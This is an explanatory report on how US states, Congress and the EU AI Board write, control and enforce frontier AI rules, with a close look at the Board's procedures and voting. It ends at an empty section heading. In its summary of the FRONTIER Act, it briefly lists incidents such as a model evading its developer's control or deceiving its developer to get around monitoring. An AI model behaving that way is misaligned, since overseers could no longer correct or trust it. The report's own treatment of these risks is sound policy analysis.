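# How States, Member States and International Bodies Shape and Keep Control of National Frontier AI Rules

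## The bodies involved and what it means to own a rule

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. National legislatures and the European Union enact them, but the wording can come from US states that legislated earlier, EU member states meeting as a board, the units of a federation, or national regulators on an international committee. Some of these bodies continue to influence how the rule develops and who enforces it, while others lose that influence as soon as the national law passes.

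### What a frontier AI rule requires

The usual legal test for a frontier model is the amount of computation used to train it. California's law of September 2025 covers models built for general use and trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), including those used in later fine-tuning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. The nearest equivalent in the EU's AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

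The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, is a fair example of such rules. It would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model before or at its release, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessment. "Large" developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years, would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This document would explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers it runs on) from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally.

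The bill addresses catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of the ways the bill lists, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

A developer must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours once it reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has happened. Such incidents include stolen weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

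The bill also provides for two kinds of outside check. Each year, an independent auditor would examine whether a large developer had complied with its own framework, so a developer that followed a mediocre framework would pass. For "very large" developers (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years), the bill adds an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. Breaches of the reporting and audit duties carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as another violation.

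California's existing law requires less. *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and civil penalties among the law's provisions, but does not list an audit requirement.

### Three powers over a rule

A body owns a rule if it has the power to write the text, control how the rule is amended or interpreted, or help enforce it. A body can easily have one of these powers without the others.

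In an imaginary federation, an AI council formed by the provinces drafts a rule that developers must report serious incidents within three days, and the national parliament enacts it word for word. A year later the national ministry, which can issue regulations under the law, changes three days to thirty and defines "serious" to cover only fatal incidents. The council can do nothing about the change, even though it wrote the whole rule. If the law also let provincial prosecutors sue companies for late reports, the provinces would have a real power of enforcement, but the ministry would still control the deadline.

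Control over amendment and interpretation gets the least attention of the three powers, but in AI it may well matter most, because so much of the substance is left to rules made under the statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. The same official could raise the computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it. This official would therefore decide much of what the Act requires of companies, regardless of who drafted it.

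State legislatures have faced the same choice about who may adjust a rule. An earlier version of California's bill let the state's attorney general adjust a key definition, but legislators removed that power and kept such changes for themselves, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's law, the RAISE Act, instead gives rule-making authority to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general and may also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This allows New York to defer to federal standards on incident reporting without amending its law.

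A body can also author a rule without holding the other two powers. California legislators in effect supplied much of the text of New York's law, but they have no say in how New York's new office interprets it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the two states' laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share one definition of catastrophic risk.

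### Four kinds of body

The bodies that produce shared rules differ mainly in where their authority comes from.

A higher-level statute can create a board of member states and assign its tasks. The main example in AI is the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), which has representatives from every EU member state. According to the European Commission, the board advises on guidelines and draft legal acts under the AI Act.

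Voluntary networks and model-law bodies depend on their members' willingness to take part. In the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, for example, US state insurance regulators jointly draft model laws for their legislatures to adopt. Each legislature decides separately whether to enact a model law and may alter the text. The law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it.

California's frontier law is not a model law in this sense, because one legislature wrote it for its own state. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Other states could borrow from it, but no formal process supports borrowing, and it can fail. A Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after a White House office wrote that it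 was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Federations can also give their units a council or chamber with a fixed role in national lawmaking. In Germany's Bundesrat, delegates of the state governments vote on federal legislation, and some kinds of bill cannot pass without their consent.

International boards bring together national authorities from different countries. The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, are central banks and bank supervisors. The standards they agree have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law.

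A chamber like the Bundesrat can therefore block some national laws outright. An advisory board, a voluntary network or an international committee mostly has to persuade, and how persuasive it is depends a lot on how many of its members support the text.

The decision procedure therefore matters. A body decides by consensus when it adopts a text without a vote because no member objects. Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour. If 24 members of a 27-member board support a draft and the other three are lukewarm and stay silent, the draft passes by consensus but fails under strict unanimity. Some institutions apply unanimity less strictly. In the Council of the EU, where national ministers legislate, an abstention does not block a unanimous decision. A single determined opponent can stop a text under either procedure, but consensus requires the opponent to object in front of colleagues.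 A delegate who would never have voted yes may find it easier to stay silent.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In the United States, the power states keep once Congress acts also depends on preemption, which is when federal law displaces state law. This happens wherever the two directly conflict, even if the federal law has no clause saying so. Congress can extend preemption by writing a clause that closes a whole subject to the states.

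A federal floor leaves stricter state rules in force, while a federal ceiling overrides them. If federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gives them 24, the state deadline applies under a floor and the federal deadline applies under a ceiling. A state deadline of 15 days would give way to the federal one in both cases.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, sets a ceiling on state regulation in the areas it covers. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States can still regulate other matters, such as the protection of minors and their own purchases of AI. In November 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, which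 states could exceed.

It can be hard to tell whether a state law is "more protective," and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides. Deadlines are easy to compare, but a state law that requires faster reports of fewer kinds of incident is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Someone, probably a court or a federal agency, would have to decide which difference counts, so the power to interpret a rule is again a separate form of control over it.

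### Why a national government might take the text, or refuse it

People tend to cite expertise first as a reason for using a joint body's text, but it looks like the weakest reason for frontier models, because so much of the knowledge is held outside government. The European Commission credits the AI Board with collecting and sharing technical and regulatory expertise among national authorities. But independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that it was adequate. The California Assembly committee noted that three advocacy groups sponsored the state's frontier bill and that Anthropic, a frontier developer, was among its supporters.

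Legitimacy is a better reason. A national rule that starts from text the states have accepted faces less opposition from them, and in the United States that opposition is widespread. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. A year earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

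An existing agreement is also convenient because legislators can see what companies have tolerated and what opponents failed to remove. The National Law Review describes a familiar pattern in Washington, in which states act while Congress debates and Congress later borrows what they built. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, made a similar case at a panel, arguing that states can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to work from (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

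The reasons to refuse are delay, dilution and loss of control. Dilution follows fairly directly from requiring consensus. Suppose a council of five members is setting a deadline for reporting incidents. Three want 72 hours, one would prefer ten days, and one will accept nothing shorter than 15 days. A majority vote would produce 72 hours, but consensus would produce 15 days or no rule at all, unless the others can offer the holdout something in exchange. A national government that wants a strict rule therefore has good reason to avoid a body that decides by consensus, while one that wants a lax rule may find it useful.

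Delay is the less convincing complaint, at least from national legislators. Waiting for a joint body to agree takes time, but Congress is also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, called the progress of his own AI bills "frustratingly slow".

The serious objection to adopting a shared text is loss of control. A government that adopts one can later change it alone only by breaking with the others, and if it leaves states free to go further, it also gives up uniformity. Industry groups emphasize the loss of uniformity. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for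 One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those figures cover all AI legislation. Only a few states have legislated on frontier models, and two of them require the same frameworks and reports, so the argument that companies face a patchwork of state laws is much weaker there. It would be stronger if more states wrote their own versions. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on the other side of the panel, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections, match them in national law, and leave ordinary conflict preemption to deal with direct contradictions.

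### The position in early December 2026

The EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Three US states have frontier laws. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and Saxena listed Illinois as the third in September 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse unless the present Congress passes it before ending in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Trahan is reworking the bill for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December.

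## Who chairs and who runs the secretariat

Under *Article 65* of the EU's AI Act, one of the 27 national representatives chairs the AI Board, and the European Commission's AI Office serves as its secretariat. The Office, which supervises general-purpose models, convenes meetings when the chair asks, prepares the agenda, and attends without a vote. Since the Board advises the Commission as well as the member states, much of its advice goes to the institution that prepares its papers. How much this matters depends on details such as who can add an item to the agenda and how many days members have to read a draft.

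### One meeting under the 2024 rules

The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) contain those details. The Board met in Brussels on 18 November 2026, for the last time under its old procedures. The time limits in the 2024 rules give the following calendar for a physical meeting on that date.

| Latest date | Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Announce the date and send a draft agenda | AI Office, after consulting the chair |
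| 11 November | Send the papers | AI Office |
| 13 November | Name any accompanying national experts | Member states |
| 15 November | Send the papers, if the matter is urgent | AI Office, with the chair's prior approval |
| 18 November | Adopt the agenda, with any changes | Members, as the meeting opens |
| 28 November | Circulate the action points | AI Office, as secretariat |
| 18 December | Circulate the draft minutes | AI Office, under the chair's responsibility |

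The AI Office normally initiates Board meetings. Under Article 65, it convenes them at the chair's request, but the Board's rules also let it call one itself after consulting the chair. It must call one if the chair or a simple majority of members (14 of the 27) asks. The Board must also meet at least twice a year, so the Commission cannot keep the states from meeting.

The Commission also drafts the agenda, through its AI Office and in consultation with the chair. A single member can only suggest an extra item, which the AI Office and the chair must "duly consider". If three member states propose an item together and give reasons, the AI Office "should" add it, although the rules use "shall" for firm duties elsewhere. The states make the final decision, because members adopt the agenda at the start of the meeting and can change it then.

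That final say over the agenda is of limited use without time to prepare. Suppose three states want the Board to give an opinion on how developers should report serious incidents. If they ask two months ahead, the AI Office can put the item on the draft agenda and circulate a paper. If they raise it on the morning of the meeting, their colleagues may agree to discuss it, but nobody will have read a draft or received instructions from their governments. The Board may issue opinions on its own initiative, but the only staff it has to write them belong to the AI Office.

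Control of the papers is probably the Commission's biggest advantage. Members receive documents seven calendar days before a meeting, which for a Wednesday meeting means five working days. In that time, a national representative has to find out what other ministries and regulators at home think. In urgent cases the limit falls to three calendar days, so papers for a Wednesday meeting could arrive on Sunday, leaving Monday and Tuesday to read them. The AI Office needs the chair's approval to shorten the period, one of the few points on which consulting the chair is not enough. If the chair and the AI Office invite written comments before a vote by correspondence, members get at least 14 days to submit them, but the two don't have to invite any.

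After the meeting, the AI Office drafts the minutes, and members have seven days to object. (As printed, the rule accepts the minutes if members *have* objected, so a "not" is evidently missing.) The AI Office then publishes the minutes and may remove confidential passages after consulting the chair.

The AI Office also has considerable influence over who attends meetings. It may limit each delegation to two people at a physical meeting. It grants observer status to outside countries with the agreement of the Board and the Commission's departments. *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, says the European Commission granted Ukraine's status after a bilateral request and does not mention the Board's consent.

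### The sub-groups

Most of the detailed work happens in sub-groups, where the Commission's position is stronger because the AI Office chairs them. Members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. The AI Office proposes each sub-group's terms of reference after consulting the Board's chair, and the Board adopts them. The AI Office also provides secretarial support, and the sub-group's chair is responsible for its reports to the Board. The same office can therefore propose a sub-group's task, run its meetings and present its results.

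This matters for who has the power to write rules, because much of what the Board endorses starts in a sub-group. In March 2026 the Board endorsed three sub-group reports, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). One document that the Commission lists as endorsed by the Board explains how the AI Act fits with the EU's medical device rules. A sub-group wrote it with a group of medical device regulators.

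The AI Office also sets the pace of work. On 24 September 2025, as the European Commission began drafting guidelines and a code of practice on transparency, it wrote to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels about nominations to a sub-group on the same subject (*Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, 2025). The sub-group's start therefore followed the Commission's own drafting schedule.

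Article 65 requires two standing sub-groups. One is for market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale, and the other is for notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the private bodies that certify products. The market surveillance group has some independence from the Board because it also serves as the cooperation group required by EU product law and can adopt recommendations in that role. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can attend its meetings, according to the European Commission's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*.

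Most of those specialists do not sit on the main Board. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the meeting of 10 September 2024 shows that members came largely from government departments, such as Finland's Ministry of Finance and Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. A ministry official can commit a government more easily than a regulator can, but is less likely to have examined an AI system. These officials have to rely on the sub-groups or the AI Office for technical questions.

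### What members asked for in March 2025

The minutes of the Board's third meeting, published as the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), give some idea of how members felt about this. The AI Office reported on many finished and forthcoming documents, including the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models and planned guidelines on the same models. Members welcomed the changes in the draft code, and several also asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods.

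In response, the AI Office arranged two online briefings, one on 3 April to present and discuss the third draft of the code, and another on 28 April about the guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. The briefings gave members more explanation, but the minutes record no promise of more time.

Members got more when they asked for something specific. Several wanted guidance on the rules for notifying authorities, and others wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties. The AI Office agreed to work on both. Those at the meeting also agreed to make technical standards a separate item on the next agenda. A request made in a meeting can evidently succeed without anyone invoking the three-state rule.

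The evidence is thin, since it comes from one meeting in the Board's first year. The minutes do not name the states, and "several" could mean four or twelve. But the AI Office drafted the minutes, and a secretariat has little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own consultation periods. The complaint was therefore probably real, and may have been stronger at the meeting than in the minutes.

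One member made suggestions about how detailed the minutes should be, and the meeting agreed that members who want their position on record must say so when they speak. Positions are therefore anonymous by default. This lets a government complain about the Commission without a public quarrel, but outsiders cannot tell which states wanted more say over the code for frontier models, and national parliaments cannot easily check what their own representatives argued.

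At the same meeting, one representative proposed a new sub-group to review the Board's rules of procedure. Several members supported the idea, and the Board agreed by consensus. The review eventually led to a new way of choosing the chair.

### From rotation to election

How to choose the chair was on the agenda of a preparatory meeting on 19 June 2024, before the Board formally existed, according to *Commission hosts high level meeting to propel EU's AI Act implementation*. Article 65 requires the chair to be a national representative and leaves the selection process and length of term to the Board's own rules.

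The September 2024 rules rotated the chair every half-year through Hungary, Poland and Denmark until the end of 2025, following the order in which they held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The rules gave the Board until 1 January 2026 to settle on a permanent method for choosing its chair.

Hungary formally held the chair for only three weeks and one meeting. Its term began at the first meeting after the rules were adopted, held on 10 December 2024 according to a Commission press release distributed by Public (2024), and ended on 31 December.

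In September 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that an elected head would take over from early 2026. Internal documents described in Bertuzzi's *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (2025) showed that in early November the states still had to decide how long the chair would serve and how often the term could be renewed, though an election in December was still possible. Three weeks later the plan had stalled because the governments could not agree in time on how to change the rules, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (2025), and Cyprus was expected to chair for the first half of 2026.

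The high threshold for changing the rules may have contributed to the delay. Article 65 requires a two-thirds majority, which is 18 states if all 27 take part, so ten governments can block a reform that the other 17 want.

Cyprus chaired the Board, and Ireland followed in the second half of 2026, each during its Council presidency. The Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, more than ten months after its deadline. Members will elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), and the next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under the new rules. The Commission describes the election as one of several notable changes but does not name the others, so it is unclear from the announcement whether members also won longer reading times, a firmer right to add agenda items, or a limit on re-election.

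Co-chairs of the Advisory Forum, in which companies, academics and civil society groups advise on the AI Act, already serve two-year terms, renewable once, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

### What a two-year chair can and cannot change

A two-year chair should gain considerably more experience than a rotating one. The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026, and five governments shared the chair for the last nine meetings, so each chaired about two. At the same pace, a two-year chair would run about eight. That is long enough to request a paper at one meeting, ask for changes at the next, and still be in the chair when the revised version comes back. Under rotation, the AI Office was the only participant in a leading role that could count on working on a long file from start to finish.

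Election also makes the chair accountable to the Board's other members, who choose the chair and can decline to do so again if the new rules allow a second term. Under rotation, the position went to the government holding the Council presidency, which was also running the Council's negotiations. In March 2026, Cyprus both chaired the Board and briefed it on the Council's talks over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Board will now have that direct link to the legislators only if its elected chair's country happens to hold the presidency.

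Such a chair could make better use of powers the position already had under the 2024 rules. A chair can demand a meeting, refuse papers that arrive only three days beforehand, and insist on corrections to draft minutes. A chair with only a few weeks left has little reason to start a dispute over any of these, while one with 18 months left might reasonably decide that a single refusal early on would make every later paper arrive sooner.

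The chair still has no staff. Article 65 gives the secretariat and the preparation of the agenda to the AI Office, and the Board's own rules cannot override the Act. Electing the chair may make the staffing problem worse. Governments usually enlarge their teams in Brussels for a Council presidency, and some of those people could help with the Board. An elected chair from a small country would have only the help that a home ministry could spare for two years, so representatives of large states might find it easier to stand.

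The chair also still depends on a home government. Each member state designates its representative for three years, renewable once, and only a representative can chair. Someone designated in September 2024 and elected chair in March 2027 would need to be redesignated six months into their term as chair. A government that disliked how its official was running the Board could decline to renew the designation.

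Other Commission advantages are easier to remove because they come from the Board's 2024 rules rather than the Act. These rules make the AI Office chair of the sub-groups, set the seven-day limit for papers, and use only a soft "should" in the three-state rule. The same two-thirds majority that introduced the election could put national officials in charge of the sub-groups or double the reading time. If the states want more influence over what the Board endorses, running the sub-groups would probably help them more than a longer term for the Board's chair, provided they can find people to do the work.

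### The argument over a Commission secretariat

The difficulty of finding technical experts is the main obstacle, and the best argument for leaving the secretariat where it is. At the March 2025 meeting, members said that their resources were strained and that they had trouble finding such experts. The AI Office's own safety team briefed them on recent developments in AI, and members showed a "keen interest" in working more closely with that team.

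In November 2026, 16 of the 27 EU governments had not finished naming a national authority to enforce the AI Act, more than a year after the August 2025 deadline, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), an Armenian-language news report. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen a body, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions. Governments this late in setting up their own regulators would struggle to staff a joint secretariat as well, though the delay doesn't prove a staff shortage, since ministries may be fighting over who gets the job.

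A poorly resourced Board would hurt small states most. Participants receive no pay, and the Commission covers travel only in exceptional cases, for one person per member state. A government with two officials working on AI cannot send people to every sub-group or write its own papers, but it can read a paper from the AI Office and object to it. If national governments had to supply the drafts, the large ones would write most of them, and a small state might well prefer the Commission's version to a large neighbour's.

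Continuity also favours the AI Office, though the election weakens this argument. While five member states held the chair in turn, the secretariat kept the files and knew what the Board had agreed.

The case against the AI Office running the secretariat rests on a conflict of interest, and it is strongest for frontier models. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, so on many subjects they can check what the AI Office tells them against their own experience. But the AI Office itself supervises general-purpose models. When the Board considers guidance on those models, the office that supervises them also presents the policy, selects the supporting information, decides when members see it and drafts the record of their views. This can tilt the result even if everyone acts in good faith, because an official with a Commission deadline to meet will naturally see seven days' notice as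 enough.

The Commission also has to enforce the rules against the governments it serves as secretariat. After many of them missed the deadline for naming an authority, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against those that had. A Commission department could therefore be preparing a meeting for national representatives while the Commission takes legal action against their governments.

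Supporters can fairly reply that member states do get their views into the text, though commenting on someone else's draft gives a government less influence than writing the first version. The second draft of a code on labelling AI-generated content, presented to the Board in March 2026, incorporated comments that member states had sent through the Board.

### Two other EU designs

EU law offers at least two ways to make a board less dependent on the institution that provides its staff. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) consists of the heads of the national privacy regulators and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Board has no staff of its own. The Supervisor provides a secretariat for analytical work and logistics and employs its staff, but they work only under the instructions of the Board's chair, according to the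 EDPB.

Under Article 75 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, staff who work for the European Data Protection Board must have separate reporting lines from those who do the European Data Protection Supervisor's own work. The two bodies can set out how they cooperate in a published memorandum. Under Article 74, the Board's chair convenes meetings and prepares the agenda, while at the AI Board the secretariat does both. The Data Protection Board's members elect the chair from among themselves for a five-year term, renewable once.

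The privacy board's chair therefore has a longer term than the AI Board's new chair will have and, more importantly, can instruct the secretariat to produce a paper by a set date. The AI Board's chair can ask the AI Office for the same thing, but the Office's staff answer to managers in the Commission.

The telecoms regulators went further. Their joint body, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), has a separate support agency in Riga, the BEREC Office. Regulation 2018/1971 gives the Office its own legal personality and a director appointed by its management board. The national regulators hold all but one of the seats on that board, and the Commission holds the other. The Commission also takes part in BEREC's Board of Regulators, which decides on the substance, but has no vote there. BEREC's chair serves for only a year, which suggests that a short term does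 less harm when the staff answer to the members.

Both designs would have drawbacks for the AI Board. An agency on the BEREC model would need a budget, premises and a management board, and its staff would start without the AI Office's knowledge of frontier models. The privacy model would be cheaper because it would need only a small team inside the AI Office that took instructions from the chair. But those officials would presumably expect to return to other Commission jobs, and might hesitate to write a paper that embarrassed a future manager. The privacy board has less of this problem because the Supervisor is independent of the Commission.

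A team under the chair's instructions would still be worth having. It could send papers out earlier, draft the opinions members request, and write the minutes in place of the Commission. It would do less to close the gap in knowledge, because the AI Office, as the developers' supervisor, would still receive their reports. To get a second opinion, the Board would need its own experts or closer work with the Scientific Panel, a group of independent specialists set up under the AI Act. The panel's chair spoke about links between the two bodies at the November 2026 meeting.

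Either design would require an amendment to Article 65. The Digital Omnibus, which the governments on the Board had negotiated in the Council, amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left the AI Office's role as secretariat unchanged.

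## How the EU board votes and what its votes do

Each member state has one vote on the AI Board, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. But a majority vote on the Board is only advisory, and the same governments cast their binding votes on AI in other bodies.

### How a text passes

Under the European AI Board's 2024 rules, members should aim for consensus "as far as possible". At a meeting, the chair can declare a text adopted if it is on the agenda and nobody objects. Members may make statements first, and the Board must take these into account when it finalises the document. Any member can insist on a formal vote. The text then needs a simple majority of all the Board's members, which means 14 of the 27 even if only 20 take part.

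Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no. For example, the European Commission's minutes of the March 2025 meeting do not list Romania as a participant, but a formal vote that day would still have required 14 votes, from 26 delegations. A state can send an alternate to vote in its representative's place, but the rules do not provide for one state to vote on behalf of another.

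Article 65 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a two-thirds majority to change the Board's own rules but leaves the "detailed arrangements for voting" to the Board. The Board therefore chose the 14-vote rule itself, and two thirds of the states could replace it.

The Board can also vote by correspondence if the chair and the AI Office propose it. The AI Office sends out the text and sets a deadline of at least five working days. Consensus does not apply in this written procedure. The text again needs 14 votes, but a government that does not reply counts as agreeing, so in principle a text could pass without any replies.

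The rules the Board adopted in September 2024 still count silence as agreement, although governments had a chance to remove that provision. They had significantly amended the draft, including the parts on decision-making, to try to reduce the Commission's influence, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board's procedures, structure*.

The new rules of November 2026 may have changed some of this, but neither the European Commission nor *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a change to voting. They would surely have mentioned a different majority, so the 14-vote rule probably survives. They could easily have left out a smaller change, such as a longer deadline for written votes. The two-thirds threshold cannot have changed, because the Act sets it and the Board has no power to amend the Act.

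### One text, two results

Suppose the AI Office drafts a recommendation on how developers of the largest models should report serious incidents. Five governments support it, six oppose it, and the other 16 have no position, perhaps because the responsible officials have not read the draft.

At a meeting, one of the six objects and asks for a vote. The 16 governments don't vote, so the text gets only five of the 14 votes it needs and fails. In written procedure, the five reply yes, the six reply no and the 16 don't reply. Their silence counts as approval, so the text passes with 21 votes.

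The six opponents have two ways to stop a written vote, but both require eight of the 16 inattentive governments to act, possibly within a week. They can ask for a meeting, which takes 14 members. Or they can persuade eight governments to abstain explicitly, which would cut the 21 votes to 13, because a failure to respond counts as agreement but an explicit abstention does not.

The result also depends on whether anyone at the meeting is willing to object. If all six opponents stay silent, the chair can declare consensus, and a text with five supporters becomes the view of the whole Board.

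The 16 silent governments did not write the recommendation or ask for any change to it, yet they appear as supporters and would find it awkward to complain later that the Commission had imposed it on them. The AI Office, which wrote the draft, also helps to choose the procedure. Ordinary members can only suggest a written vote or, in large numbers, object to one. The chair is the main safeguard, since the rules say that the chair and the AI Office propose the procedure together.

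The silence rule is reasonable for routine texts, such as a sub-group's terms of reference. Fourteen votes out of 27 is hard to reach when governments struggle to staff the Board, and without the rule these texts would fail because half the ministries forgot to reply. The argument is much weaker for guidance on frontier models, where the chair ought to insist on a meeting.

### Advice on fifteen subjects

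Article 66 of the AI Act lists the Board's tasks in points (a) to (o). Most concern the national authorities: sharing expertise, aligning administrative practice, supporting joint inspections, and helping with the test environments known as regulatory sandboxes. The Board can also issue recommendations and written opinions on codes of practice, Commission guidelines, technical standards and possible changes to the Act.

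A few of the Board's tasks deal directly with the most capable models. It advises on how the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and gives opinions on "qualified alerts", the formal warnings that the Scientific Panel can send to the AI Office when it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Board also receives member states' opinions on those alerts.

The Board cannot order a company, a national authority or the Commission to do anything under any of its fifteen tasks. If it unanimously said that the Commission's guidelines define "serious incident" too narrowly, the Commission could leave them unchanged. The opinion would still carry weight, because the Commission would have to explain itself to 27 governments, some of whose votes it will need on other matters.

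EU law can give such a board more power. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Data Protection Board settles disputes between national privacy regulators with binding decisions, normally adopted by two thirds of its members. In 2023 the Irish regulator did not plan to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the Data Protection Board instructed it to do so, and it fined the company €1.2 billion. Although this model already existed when the AI Act was drafted, the Act gives the AI Board no equivalent power.

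### The code of practice

The Board came closest to a decision with legal weight in the summer of 2025, over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, developers that sign it carry out evaluations including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), adversarial testing and simulations, and use the results to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

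Article 56, as it then stood, required the AI Office and the Board to assess whether the code of practice covered the Act's duties, and to publish their assessment. Independent experts finished the text on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission described it as still awaiting the member states' endorsement. The Commission then found the code adequate and noted that the Board would issue a separate assessment. According to the Commission, both it and the Board had confirmed the code's adequacy by 1 August, one day before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

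The Board could in theory have rejected the code, but this would probably have achieved little. The Act let the Commission write common rules itself if no code was ready in time or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate, but not on the basis of a negative assessment from the Board alone. A rejection would mainly have caused embarrassment and made companies hesitate to sign a code that the member states had publicly opposed, with the duties about to start. Governments could have used the threat of rejection to ask for changes earlier in the year, while the experts were still drafting, but by July they had 22 days and a finished text to accept or reject.

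Commenting on a code during drafting is a more useful power for governments than voting on it afterwards, because the wording can still change. Governments commented in this way on the later code for labelling AI-generated content.

### Enforcement without a vote

Article 88 gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties on general-purpose models. These powers took effect in August 2026 for new models and follow in August 2027 for those already on the market. National authorities cannot use these powers themselves, but they can ask the Commission to do so when they need help with their own cases.

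Enforcement can involve four steps, and the Board has a formal role before only one of them. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer without an opinion from the Board. In November 2026, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

Article 92 then lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or bring in independent experts if the information is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. The Office can also demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this only "after consulting the Board", whose answer does not bind it. The 2024 rules would let the Office collect a formal opinion from the Board in a week by written procedure, counting governments that do not reply as in favour.

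Even so, the duty to consult the Board has some legal value. EU courts can annul a decision if an institution skipped an essential procedural step, and a developer that wanted to resist an evaluation would check whether the Board had been consulted. The requirement may therefore protect the company under investigation better than it protects the governments' influence.

Article 93 allows the Commission, after an evaluation, to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Board does not vote on these requests or fines, though under the Act the Commission should inform it of fines "as appropriate".

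In a recent open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations urged the European Council, where the heads of government meet, to back full enforcement against frontier developers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. The leaders can press the Commission to act, but neither they nor their representatives on the Board can start a case.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved

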